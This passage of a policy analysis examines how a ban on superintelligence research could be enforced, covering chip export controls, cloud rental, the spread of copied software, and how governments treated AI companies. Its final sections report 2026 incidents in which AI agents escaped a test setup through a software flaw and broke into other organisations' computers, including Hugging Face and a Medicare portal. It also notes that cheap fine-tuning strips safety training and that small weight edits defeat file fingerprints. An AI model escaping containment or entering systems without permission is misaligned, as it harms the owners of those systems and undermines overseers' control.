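Chinese officials say the controls have only strengthened the country's AI industry. This is plausible because a company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from a domestic supplier, and the extra sales pay for research and new factories. China's own policy partly supports this argument. After Washington lifted its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of it, presumably in part to protect demand for Chinese alternatives.

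Chinese production has so far replaced little of the supply the controls cut off. Epoch expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, David Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will make only 1–2% as much advanced AI compute as the United States in 2026. He adds that Huawei's latest chip lags behind the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022.

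Output can grow even as its share falls, because Nvidia is growing very fast. Huawei plans large improvements by 2030, and it might have invested less if its customers could have kept buying American chips. The United States also restricts the machines and components that Chinese factories need, which limits Chinese production. Controls on finished chips alone would probably encourage that production more than the combined controls do.

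For a ban on AI research, the long-term effect of export controls matters more than the present gap. The United States can withhold chips from a country that refuses to join a ban only while that country depends on foreign suppliers. If China built its own complete chip supply chain, export controls would be much less effective against it, and it could supply chips to other countries outside the ban.

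### Renting chips that stay where they are

A developer can train a model on chips abroad without owning or importing them. Someone in Beijing can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre, send instructions over the internet and download the trained model. At an assumed price of $3 an hour per chip, a thousand rented H100s could complete a run of 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's limit, in 12 days for about $860,000.

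American law generally allows Chinese customers to rent computing power from US cloud providers. Epoch notes that providers must check customers against sanctions lists and observe restrictions on certain uses. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that a provider might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer would train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. But ordinary customers may rent as much as they want, even on chips that need a licence for export to China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that providers do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers and do not appear to disclose it to the US government.

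Congress has considered closing this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would allow the Commerce Department to require licences for remote use of controlled chips, as it does for exports. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it is not known to have become law. In January 2024, the Commerce Department also proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large training runs, but it is not known to have finalised the rule.

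A provider would need to know who controls its customer and who uses the chips, because checking nationality at the point of sale would not be enough. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found American companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

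In one respect, renting chips is easier to police than smuggling them. The provider still has the chips, so it can keep records and cut off a customer the same day, whereas a government cannot recall a server that has reached another country. But the provider has to notice the forbidden work before it finishes. After that, the customer can download the model's weights, and ending the contract will not get them back.

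Clause 12 of ControlAI's draft for the United Kingdom would create a register of compute suppliers. The Secretary of State, a senior government minister, would choose which suppliers to regulate, giving priority to those with a large share of the national supply. The minister would publish the list and review it at least once a year. The government could see the suppliers' customer records on request, but could use the information only to carry out or enforce the Act.

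The clause would reveal more about British customers than American law does, but it has gaps. It does not explicitly require suppliers to verify a customer's identity, and they have to record the customer's purpose only "so far as is known", so a supplier that asks no questions may have little to record. The clause covers anyone who makes compute available "in the United Kingdom", which would include a data centre in Slough with a customer in Brazil. It is less clear whether it would include a Malaysian provider with a customer in Leeds, and even if it did, British officials would have trouble collecting a civil penalty from that provider.

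### Why chips are easier to control than most contraband

Smugglers could not start making their own advanced AI chips, because a new factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build. The chips come from a handful of companies. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, produce almost all the specialised memory the chips need. Illegal drugs are easier to produce, and when police close a drug laboratory, another often soon replaces it, because many people know how to make the drug and the ingredients are cheap.

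A few governments could therefore limit the supply before chips reach the thousands of companies that buy them. The United States already claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology, which gives its rules force in Taiwan. Manufacturers can also record each chip's serial number and first buyer, and their staff and distributors can notice suspicious orders.

Chips are much harder to control after the first sale. An H100 chip costs about as much as a car and is small enough to carry by hand. It is also legal to own in most countries, so a trader can mix illegal sales with legal ones, and officers who find a chip have no obvious reason to seize it. About 20 million advanced chips are already in use. Stopping production would not remove them, and better algorithms would let their owners do more with each one until it wore out. A ban that began by controlling the factories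 would also have to track existing chips within each country.

### Making exports depend on other countries' laws

Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to use America's position in the chip supply to influence other countries. Their Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Sanders introduced in the Senate in March 2026, would stop construction and upgrades of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed certain safeguards. It is separate from the bill to ban superintelligence and has no prison terms of its own.

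The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would also require the Commerce Department to prohibit exports of computing hardware to any country without comparable laws, if the hardware is for an AI data centre or for training or running AI models at scale. The prohibition would cover networking and storage equipment as well as chips, and would extend to re-exports and sales within those countries. It would apply to allies such as Britain and Japan as well as to China.

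Few countries could meet the condition soon. The required laws include government approval of AI products before release, protection for workers against losing their jobs to AI, a guarantee that data centres do not raise electricity bills, and union jobs at every new site. The export ban would start the day the Act took effect, even if the United States had not yet passed those laws itself. Unless the Commerce Department read "comparable" very generously, the ban would amount to a nearly worldwide embargo.

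Congress could give other governments a more realistic choice by setting a narrower condition. It could offer chips to any country that banned the same research and let inspectors count its hardware. This offer would appeal most to countries that want AI for permitted uses but cannot make the chips. But other producers would have a reason to sell to countries that refused, so the United States would need Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to impose the same terms.

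## Can enforcement stop software that has already been copied worldwide?

Seizing a smuggled chip leaves the smuggler with one fewer, but seizing a drive that holds a model's weights may not stop the owner from using the model, because any other copy works just as well. Governments can try to remove every copy of a piece of software, make copies harder to get or use, or punish the people who supply them. They have tried all of these against encryption, pirated films, malicious programs and a tool for hiding cryptocurrency payments. They have rarely removed every copy, but they have sometimes made software much less popular, at least for a while.

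### Why removing every copy rarely works

Suppose 100,000 people have downloaded a file, and a new law leads 99.9% of them to delete it, leaving 100 copies. If everyone who has the file then gives a copy to one new person each day, there will be more than 100,000 copies again after ten days.

PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program that encrypts emails and files so that only the intended recipient can read them, spread in much this way. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released it for free in June 1991. Other people posted it on the internet, and users abroad soon had it. American law at the time treated strong encryption as a weapon, and exporting it without a licence carried up to ten years in prison.

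The US Customs Service began investigating Zimmermann in 1993, but PGP kept spreading. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology offered a version to Americans and Canadians from 1994, and copies again turned up overseas. The university's press also printed the source code as a book, because the government did not apply the export rules to printed matter. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of a later version and rebuilt the program from them, so nobody had to export it in electronic form.

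Prosecutors dropped the case against Zimmermann in January 1996 without charging him. Four years later, after courts had begun to treat source code as speech, the government let people post encryption source code online as long as they notified officials.

The export rules had more effect on companies. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, gave most foreign users a version with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message encrypted by this version in eight days, using spare time on ordinary computers. For most of the 1990s, the law weakened the encryption that people abroad got with their everyday software, although anyone determined enough could get PGP.

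### Deleting a program by remote control

Police have come closest to removing every copy of a program when it regularly fetches instructions from a server. Emotet, malware that criminals used to break into computers and then sell the access, worked this way. It had infected more than a million machines by January 2021, when police took over the network that controlled it.

An operation of this kind starts with investigators in several countries mapping the servers. Europol, the EU's police agency, shares intelligence among them and keeps one force from spoiling another's case. Eurojust, its counterpart for prosecutors, helps with the legal requests. Each country then obtains warrants for the servers on its own territory, because police have no power abroad. The teams carry out their raids at the same time so that the operators don't learn of a raid in one country and move their servers in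 the others.

Authorities from eight countries took part in the Emotet case. Infected computers began contacting servers under police control, and German police used that connection to send an update that removed Emotet from the machines in April 2021. But the source code survived, and by November criminals were building a new Emotet network.

A government could not delete an open-weight AI model this way. People can run it on a computer with no internet connection, so the developer cannot recall it. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had shared them publicly through BitTorrent, a system in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another without a central server. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the weights remained easy to find. In April 2024, a team at Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 soon after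 publishing it because they had forgotten a required safety test, but other people had already saved the weights and reposted them.

The destruction order in ControlAI's draft, which covers a convicted company's weights and every backup, could therefore succeed only if the company had not shared the model with anyone.

### What closing a file-sharing site achieves

Enforcement can make pirated films and music less convenient to get, even though they are as easy to copy as model weights. Economists have measured the effects of crackdowns by comparing the places or products they affected with others they did not.

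In January 2012, American authorities shut down Megaupload, one of the world's largest sites for storing and sharing files. In *Gone in 60 Seconds* (2014), Brett Danaher and Michael Smith compared online film sales in 12 countries. Sales rose more in countries where Megaupload had been more popular, which suggests that some of its users began to pay. They estimated that digital revenue for three large studios increased by 6.5–8.5% over the 18 weeks after the shutdown. The film industry's trade association helped fund the research centre where they worked, though their method could also have found that the shutdown had no effect.

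Christian Peukert, Jörg Claussen and Tobias Kretschmer found in *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues* (2017) that only films opening in many cinemas gained at the box office from the shutdown. Average revenue fell, perhaps because people who had watched pirated copies of smaller films were no longer recommending them to friends.

Sweden tried to deter users instead of closing a site. A law that took effect in April 2009 let copyright owners ask a court to make internet companies identify suspected file sharers. Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang compared Sweden with its neighbours in *Piracy and Music Sales* (2014) and estimated that the law cut total internet traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36% during its first six months. Almost all of the effect then disappeared, probably because there was little enforcement. People had apparently responded to a risk of being caught that was much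 smaller than they feared, as the research on deterrence would predict.

Users can also switch to another site. In June 2011 police closed kino.to, the most popular site for pirated video in Germany. *Catch Me If You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) tracked the browsing of about 20,000 people in Germany and other countries. The closure did little to reduce piracy because users quickly found alternatives. It also split the market among many smaller sites, which would make the next crackdown harder.

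These studies measure how many people use illegal copies, which is what matters to a film studio because it gains from every customer who pays. That number is a poor measure of whether a ban on superintelligence works, because the few people who keep looking for a dangerous model may be the ones who would do the most harm with it.

### Services that sell attacks

Police have much more experience with booters, websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. A customer pays a few tens of dollars a month and enters a target, and the service floods it with so much traffic that it stops working. Many customers are teenagers who want to disconnect a rival from an online game.

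In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Ben Collier and colleagues used five years of attack records to measure the effects of several interventions against booters, which are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect, and takedowns of single booters reduced attacks only briefly. Broader disruption reduced attacks for longer. In 2016, the website HackForums closed the section where many booters advertised, and attacks fell for 13 weeks. An FBI operation in December 2018 that combined arrests with the seizure of 15 web addresses reduced attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

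A second study of the December 2018 website seizures, APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020), found less benefit. One booter already had a spare web address, which entered a list of the world's million most popular sites within three days. The study concluded that the seizures did not help victims, since the machines behind the attacks probably remained online. The two studies used different traffic data, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but neither suggests that it was permanent.

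The largest campaign against booters so far began in December 2022, with a second wave of seizures in May 2023. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) combined data on attacks, visits to the seized sites and conversations among users. More than half of the booters seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, as did all of those seized in the second. But the new sites attracted 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones. Worldwide attacks fell by 20–40% after the first wave, for at most about six weeks, and the second wave had little effect.

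So a service can return within a day and still lose most of its customers, because they no longer know where to find it or whether it is a police trap. Some operators left the market. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) says it would be "a win" if booters stopped being casual tools for teenagers and served only more committed criminals. CIBERIA's *Takedown of a DDoS-as-a-Service Operation* describes a later action, led by Europol and the FBI and coordinated from Poland, in which police arrested four people and seized nine web addresses.

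Enforcement against booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, succeeds if it drives out teenagers, even if committed criminals remain, because each attack does limited damage. A ban on AI research would have to stop the committed users too.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a test case for what a government can do about software that nobody can switch off. It is a set of programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain, which is a shared record of transactions that thousands of computers keep. Anyone can see which Ethereum account has paid which, but Tornado Cash hides the link between the account that deposits money and the account that receives it. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 10 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a pool and keeps a secret code. Later, the user withdraws the same sum to a new account by giving a mathematical proof that they know one of the codes, without revealing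 which. If 1,000 people have made deposits, an observer guessing at random has a 0.1% chance of matching a withdrawal to its deposit.

Tornado Cash's developers gave up their power to change its pools in 2020. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury alleged that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. The project's website went offline and GitHub, the main site for sharing code, removed the source code, but the pools kept working.

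Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of the sanctions in *Regulating decentralized systems*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They found an immediate and lasting effect on the number and variety of users and on the volume of transactions. Yet for most of the pools, net flows (deposits minus withdrawals) recovered and then exceeded their earlier level. Many users left, but those who remained deposited more than they withdrew.

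The loss of users also reduced privacy for those who stayed. If the number of depositors in a pool falls from 1,000 to 100, a random guess about which of them made a withdrawal is ten times as likely to be right. The Treasury could therefore weaken the program by frightening away law-abiding users, even though it could not shut the program down.

The computers that run Ethereum might also have blocked the payments. They take turns proposing the next batch of transactions, about every 12 seconds, and a proposer can leave out any payment that involves Tornado Cash. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025) discusses how far proposers cooperated with the sanctions, and Brownworth and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Even if 90% of proposers refused a payment, it would wait only ten turns on average, or about two minutes. A block on payments therefore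 works only if nearly all proposers join in, and the same is true of websites that agree not to host an AI model.

A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its authority in imposing the sanctions, because programs that nobody can change are not "property" under the sanctions law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026).

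### Punishing the people who supplied it

Police arrested two of the three founders of the program Tornado Cash. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed. In the United States, a jury convicted Roman Storm in 2025 of conspiracy to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and evade sanctions, according to DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal*.

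The conviction carries at most five years in prison, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an industry group that supports Storm. His lawyers have asked the judge to overturn the conviction. She has scheduled a retrial on the other two charges for 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). The retrial would start almost five years after the sanctions and more than two years after the Treasury lost in the appeals court.

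Storm's supporters say that if the verdict stands, the government will have "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer" whose code others misuse, Crypto Valley Journal reports. Prosecutors made a narrower argument at trial, that Storm and his partners ran a business, paid for its website and profited from a digital token. Someone who publishes a model's weights may do nothing more, so this theory would fit their case badly. A ban on AI research would have to make publication itself a crime, which would be more open to a free-speech challenge.

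Prosecutions of suppliers have been slow elsewhere too. Zimmermann was under investigation for about three years, and Megaupload's founder, Kim Dotcom, was still fighting extradition from New Zealand more than a decade after the site closed. These delays matter less if the aim is to deter future suppliers, because three years under threat of prison would worry other programmers even without a charge. But Collier and colleagues found that publicised court cases had no consistent effect on booter attacks, which is a reason to doubt that a few trials would deter many people.

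Punishment is more likely to work against the developers of large AI models, because only a few organisations can train a frontier model, whereas thousands of people can write a booter. Most of these organisations are well-known companies with executives to prosecute and assets to seize. A credible threat of prison would probably stop those within the government's reach from publishing new weights, though it would do little about weights already public.

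### What the authorities could still reach

A government that wanted to limit the use of a published model could still put pressure on several kinds of company:

| Target | What the authorities could require | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that host models | Remove the weights and altered versions | BitTorrent, foreign sites and private exchanges |
| Cloud companies | Refuse to run the model; report customers who try | Privately owned chips and foreign cloud companies |
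| Companies that build products on it | Withdraw the products | Private use of the same model |
| The original developer | Stop publishing new versions and tools | Every version already published |
| People with private copies | Delete them on pain of prosecution | Most copies, unless police search the right device |

Hosting sites are the easiest target because a few of them serve most users. Hugging Face, the largest, could remove a model from its site within minutes. People who wanted the model for ordinary work would mostly switch to a lawful one. Anyone else could still download it elsewhere. Downloading a 200-gigabyte model takes about four and a half hours at 100 megabits per second.

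Cloud companies could search their servers for the model using its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents. But changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, while the model behaves almost exactly as before. The companies could use looser comparisons, such as checking whether most of the weights match, but they would have to inspect customers' files, and a customer could keep the file encrypted until it is used.

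Many people would not need a cloud company to run a copied model. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120B to run on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, such as one H100. DeepSeek-R1 is much larger. Its 671 billion weights take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave a set of sixteen H100s unmonitored, and their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory could run it. The treaty avoids this problem for now because it would let people keep using existing models.

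People who have a copy of a model can also change it cheaply. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from a Meta model with 70 billion weights, using one processor and less than $200. A developer's promise that its published model will refuse dangerous requests therefore gives little protection against someone who has the weights.

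The results for file sharing, booters and Tornado Cash probably overstate how well enforcement would work against private copies of a model, because those services all depended on other people. Megaupload needed uploaders, a booter needs customers who can find it, and Tornado Cash hides each user among the others. A private copy of a model needs only chips and electricity, so it stays just as useful if enforcement scares away other users.

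A ban could make old weights more valuable. Open-weight models become outdated within months because developers publish better ones. If a ban ended those releases, the last published models would remain the best that most people could get. A covert group might also improve them with new methods and further training.

### How far behind are the open models?

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, using an index that combines many tests. A year earlier, it had put the gap at between 5 and 22 months, depending on the test. The later estimate depends on how well the tests capture real ability, and the true gap is larger if developers of open models train them specifically to do well on such tests.

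The gap between closed and open models determines how much warning a government would have. If a closed model showed a dangerous ability and the company kept its weights secure, a three-month gap would give the government about that long to stop anyone from publishing a model with the same ability, while a 15-month gap would leave time to pass a law first. The ban on development in ControlAI's draft bill would take effect three months after royal assent, and by then open models might have caught up with the closed models that existed when the bill passed. The warning would matter most if the dangerous ability were AI research, because a covert group that downloaded such a model would need few experts.

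But the gap might widen under a ban. Developers of open models learn from closed ones, partly by training on their answers, so they would progress more slowly if the leading companies stopped. If a ban covered all large training runs, they would have to stop too. A gap measured in a competitive market is therefore weak evidence of how quickly they would advance under an effective ban. The gap matters most in the months before a ban takes effect, when every developer is still free to publish.

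### Britain's law against possessing an AI tool

Britain has already banned possession of one kind of AI software. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a tool "made or adapted" for creating sexual abuse images of children. The maximum sentence is five years. A tool can be a program, information in electronic form or a service, so the offence covers a file of model weights as well as a website that runs the model for paying customers.

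The government explains its reasons in a factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Offenders take ordinary image models, train them further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The law already banned the images but not the adapted models. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that tracks down child abuse images online and has them removed, found a web page linking to models adapted to generate images of 128 named victims.

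The definition depends on what somebody made or adapted the tool to do. It does not cover a general image model merely because a user could misuse it, and according to the factsheet the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The offence is much easier to prove than building a superintelligence would be, because the training images, a model's name or an advertisement may reveal the tool's purpose, and almost nobody will argue that the purpose was legitimate. The American bill's ban on possession, as Reason describes it, would be much broader.

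People accused of possession have a defence if they can prove that they did not know or have reason to suspect what the tool was, or that someone sent it to them without being asked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A hosting company is not liable if it did not know what a user had stored and promptly removed it after finding out. Ministers can permit organisations to hold such models for testing. A ban on dangerous weights would need similar rules, and probably a period in which people could delete files they had downloaded legally.

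The offence also reaches further than ControlAI's draft because it covers what British citizens and companies do abroad. Directors are guilty along with the company if they consent to the crime or connive at it. A separate provision, *Purported intimate image generators*, applies to people who make or supply tools for producing fake intimate images.

The Act received royal assent on 29 April 2026, according to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), but ministers decide when section 72 takes effect. In late July, the official text still listed the section as not in force. Mondaq's *Crime And Police Act 2026* (2026) reports that regulations made on 2 September brought other parts of the Act into force on 26 October. No one is known to have been prosecuted under the new offence.

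It is therefore too early to tell whether the law reduces the supply of these tools. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in the whole of 2025. That rise came before the offence could have had much effect, and it partly depends on how hard the IWF looked. A better test would be to count the adapted models on offer before and after the law takes effect, on both ordinary and hidden websites. If the models disappeared only from ordinary sites, the law would have made them harder to find without removing them.

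Finding private copies will be harder. Another part of the Act lets border officers make travellers unlock devices that the officers reasonably suspect contain abuse images. A scan then takes about 15 seconds, but it recognises only images already in a police database. Officers could scan for the weights of known models in a similar way, but might miss a model that its owner had altered. A traveller could also leave the file at home and download it again after crossing the border.

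## Would governments carry out the threat?

Police and inspectors can enforce a ban only if their government lets them. A government would lose little by jailing the members of a small covert group, but it would find it much harder to act against a company that works openly, employs thousands of people and supplies the armed forces. The government would know that the company had broken the law, and would have to decide whether punishing it was worth the harm to jobs and military supplies.

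### Why a government might back down

A threat is credible if the people it targets believe the government will carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, explains why a sensible government's threats may not be credible. In its example, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it says it will not pay for dams there. But once people have built houses, dams cost less than letting the houses flood, so the government builds them. People foresee this and ignore the announcement.

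A ban on AI research could fail in the same way. Suppose a government expects to lose 60 units of value if it prosecutes its largest AI company, and 40 if it lets the company keep breaking the law. The government loses nothing by announcing the ban if the company obeys, but once the company disobeys, the government loses less by not prosecuting. The company can work this out in advance, so it disobeys, and the government loses 40 units that it would have kept if its threat had been believable.

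Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up their freedom to choose. An army that burns the bridge behind it shows the enemy that it cannot retreat. Similarly, if the government would lose 65 units instead of 40 by backing down, it would prefer to prosecute and lose 60. The company would then obey, and the government would never have to prosecute.

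This affects the earlier estimate that dissolution would deter a hypothetical large company if the risk exceeded 13%. If the company trained its models openly, detection would be certain, so the chance that the government would then dissolve it would have to exceed 13%. Executives who thought their company was too valuable to close might put that chance much lower.

### What would it cost to stop alone?

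The largest AI companies have become important to public finances. California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). According to budget projections, this money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. Armed forces also want the technology. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

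Rivalry with China is a stronger reason to back down. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Newer evidence roughly supports that estimate: in January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The true lead may be longer, because American companies have stronger models they have not released.

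Catching up is also easier than overtaking. If American companies stopped, Chinese developers would soon have no new American models to learn from, and they have far less compute. Six months is therefore a reasonable guess at how soon a Chinese company would reach the point where American companies stopped, but a poor guide to how soon it would build a superintelligence.

Even so, the prospect of losing the lead would weaken a ban from the start. If American executives expected Congress to lift the ban once a Chinese company caught up, they would have reason to keep their research teams together and continue buying chips for permitted work. They might also try to delay any prosecution until then.

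### How often do large companies get convicted?

American prosecutors have been wary of destroying big companies since 2002, when a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice. The firm was already losing clients over Enron, and the case put it out of business. About 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

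Prosecutors now often offer a large company a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they file charges, suspend them, and drop them after a few years if the company pays a fine and reforms. Under a non-prosecution agreement, they file no charges at all. The law professor Brandon Garrett described in *Too Big to Jail* (2014) how these agreements had become a common way to settle cases against the biggest companies. His later study of about 300 agreements made between 2001 and 2014 found that prosecutors had charged individual officers or employees in only about a third of the cases.

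Most of the companies that US federal courts convict are small. According to the US Sentencing Commission, about 70% of the organisations sentenced over three decades had fewer than 50 employees. The number sentenced each year fell from about 300 in 2000 to 90 in 2021. Enforcement has also weakened recently. By August 2025, the Trump administration had halted or dropped enforcement against 165 companies, about a quarter of them in technology, according to Public Citizen, which campaigns for tougher regulation of business. The SEC's enforcement actions fell by more than half in the three years to 2026.

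Boeing's case shows how hard it can be to convict a company that a country depends on. Two of its 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement over a charge that it had deceived the aviation regulator. The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms of the plea. The department then offered a non-prosecution agreement instead, and in November 2025 the judge reluctantly dismissed the charge. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

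Britain has a similar record. Rolls-Royce agreed in 2017 to pay £497 million under a deferred prosecution agreement over bribery in several countries. Two years later the Serious Fraud Office ended its investigation of individuals at the company without charging anyone.

A conviction may not last either, because an American president can pardon a federal offender. In 2025 President Trump pardoned Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, who had already served four months in prison. He also pardoned the company behind another exchange, BitMEX, which a court had fined $100 million.

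Executives sometimes receive long prison sentences. Elizabeth Holmes of the blood-testing company Theranos got more than 11 years, and Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX got 25. But both companies had collapsed before the trials, so the government had nothing left to protect. These cases are better evidence that it would punish a failed AI start-up than a successful laboratory.

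### What happened after AI agents broke into other people's computers?

The hacking incidents of 2026 give some idea of how governments treat leading AI companies. In July, OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability with weaker safeguards than usual. The models escaped through a flaw in the only software linking the test to the internet, then took about 17,000 actions against Hugging Face, according to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026). Anthropic found that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed.

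If a person had done this, prosecutors could probably have charged them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, told a Senate hearing that the reports would read like an indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). But the law punishes people who deliberately enter a computer without permission, and prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at the companies is known to have told the agents to attack anyone.

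American courts often attribute an employee's intentions to the company, but they have no established rule for attributing the aims of software. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not rely on current law to bring a charge. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI, argued that only the first company could claim to be surprised, because after several incidents a company that runs similar tests knows what might happen.

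Mondaq's commentary suggests that a company might instead be liable under the part of the Act that covers recklessness, if it deliberately disabled safeguards and left its models connected to the internet. But recklessness in that provision concerns the damage, and the prosecutor must still prove that the access was intentional. The provision would therefore help a prosecutor only if a court accepted Kajunju's argument or a similar one.

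Federal officials showed little interest in stretching the law. By late September the FBI had announced no investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026). FBI director Kash Patel suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Attorney General Todd Blanche promised to investigate anyone in AI who broke a criminal law but had no plans to regulate the industry. No federal charges over the incidents were known by early December.

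State governments did more. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI in August (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama and California then issued subpoenas, and Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless outsiders supervised it (Tom's Hardware, *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company a year earlier, also served a subpoena (Karl Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

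On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The state wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified. The case is civil and names two OpenAI organisations but no executives. It seeks $2,500 from each organisation for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The same article reports that OpenAI had told the state of more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents.

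The penalties would come to $400,000 if the court counted 80 violations, or $85 million if it counted each of the 17,000 actions against Hugging Face. Having to give up profits could cost the company much more. California sued even though it depends heavily on AI money, which is some evidence that governments will sometimes act against a valuable industry. But the state did not try to close the company or send anyone to prison.

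### Australia's response

On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not email the government until 10 September, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and the Prime Minister's office heard of it nine days later. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent saw patients' records.

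Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable and said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Federal police later told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government was itself the victim and could have made that report at any time.

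Diplomacy may have played a part in Australia's restraint. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) notes that the breach came when Australia's rules for technology companies were already causing friction with Washington. There was also a legal reason, since the agent apparently broke no Australian law then in force.

In November Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the breach. It plans a regulator with power to impose large penalties, and will consider making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI system from causing serious harm. Under such an offence, the prosecutor does not have to prove that anyone meant the system to break in, but the company has to show that it took proper precautions. Britain has used this approach against corporate bribery since 2011, and Australia adopted it for foreign bribery in 2024. Legislation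 on AI safety is due in 2027 and would presumably not cover the June breach.

These cases are an imperfect test of a ban. The companies did not set out to hack anyone. A company that trained a forbidden model would be breaking the law on purpose, and a prosecutor could prove that from the company's own plans. Governments also held back largely because of gaps in the law, which a new statute could close, though those gaps do not explain why the Australian government never reported the breach to its own police.

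### Who wants a ban?

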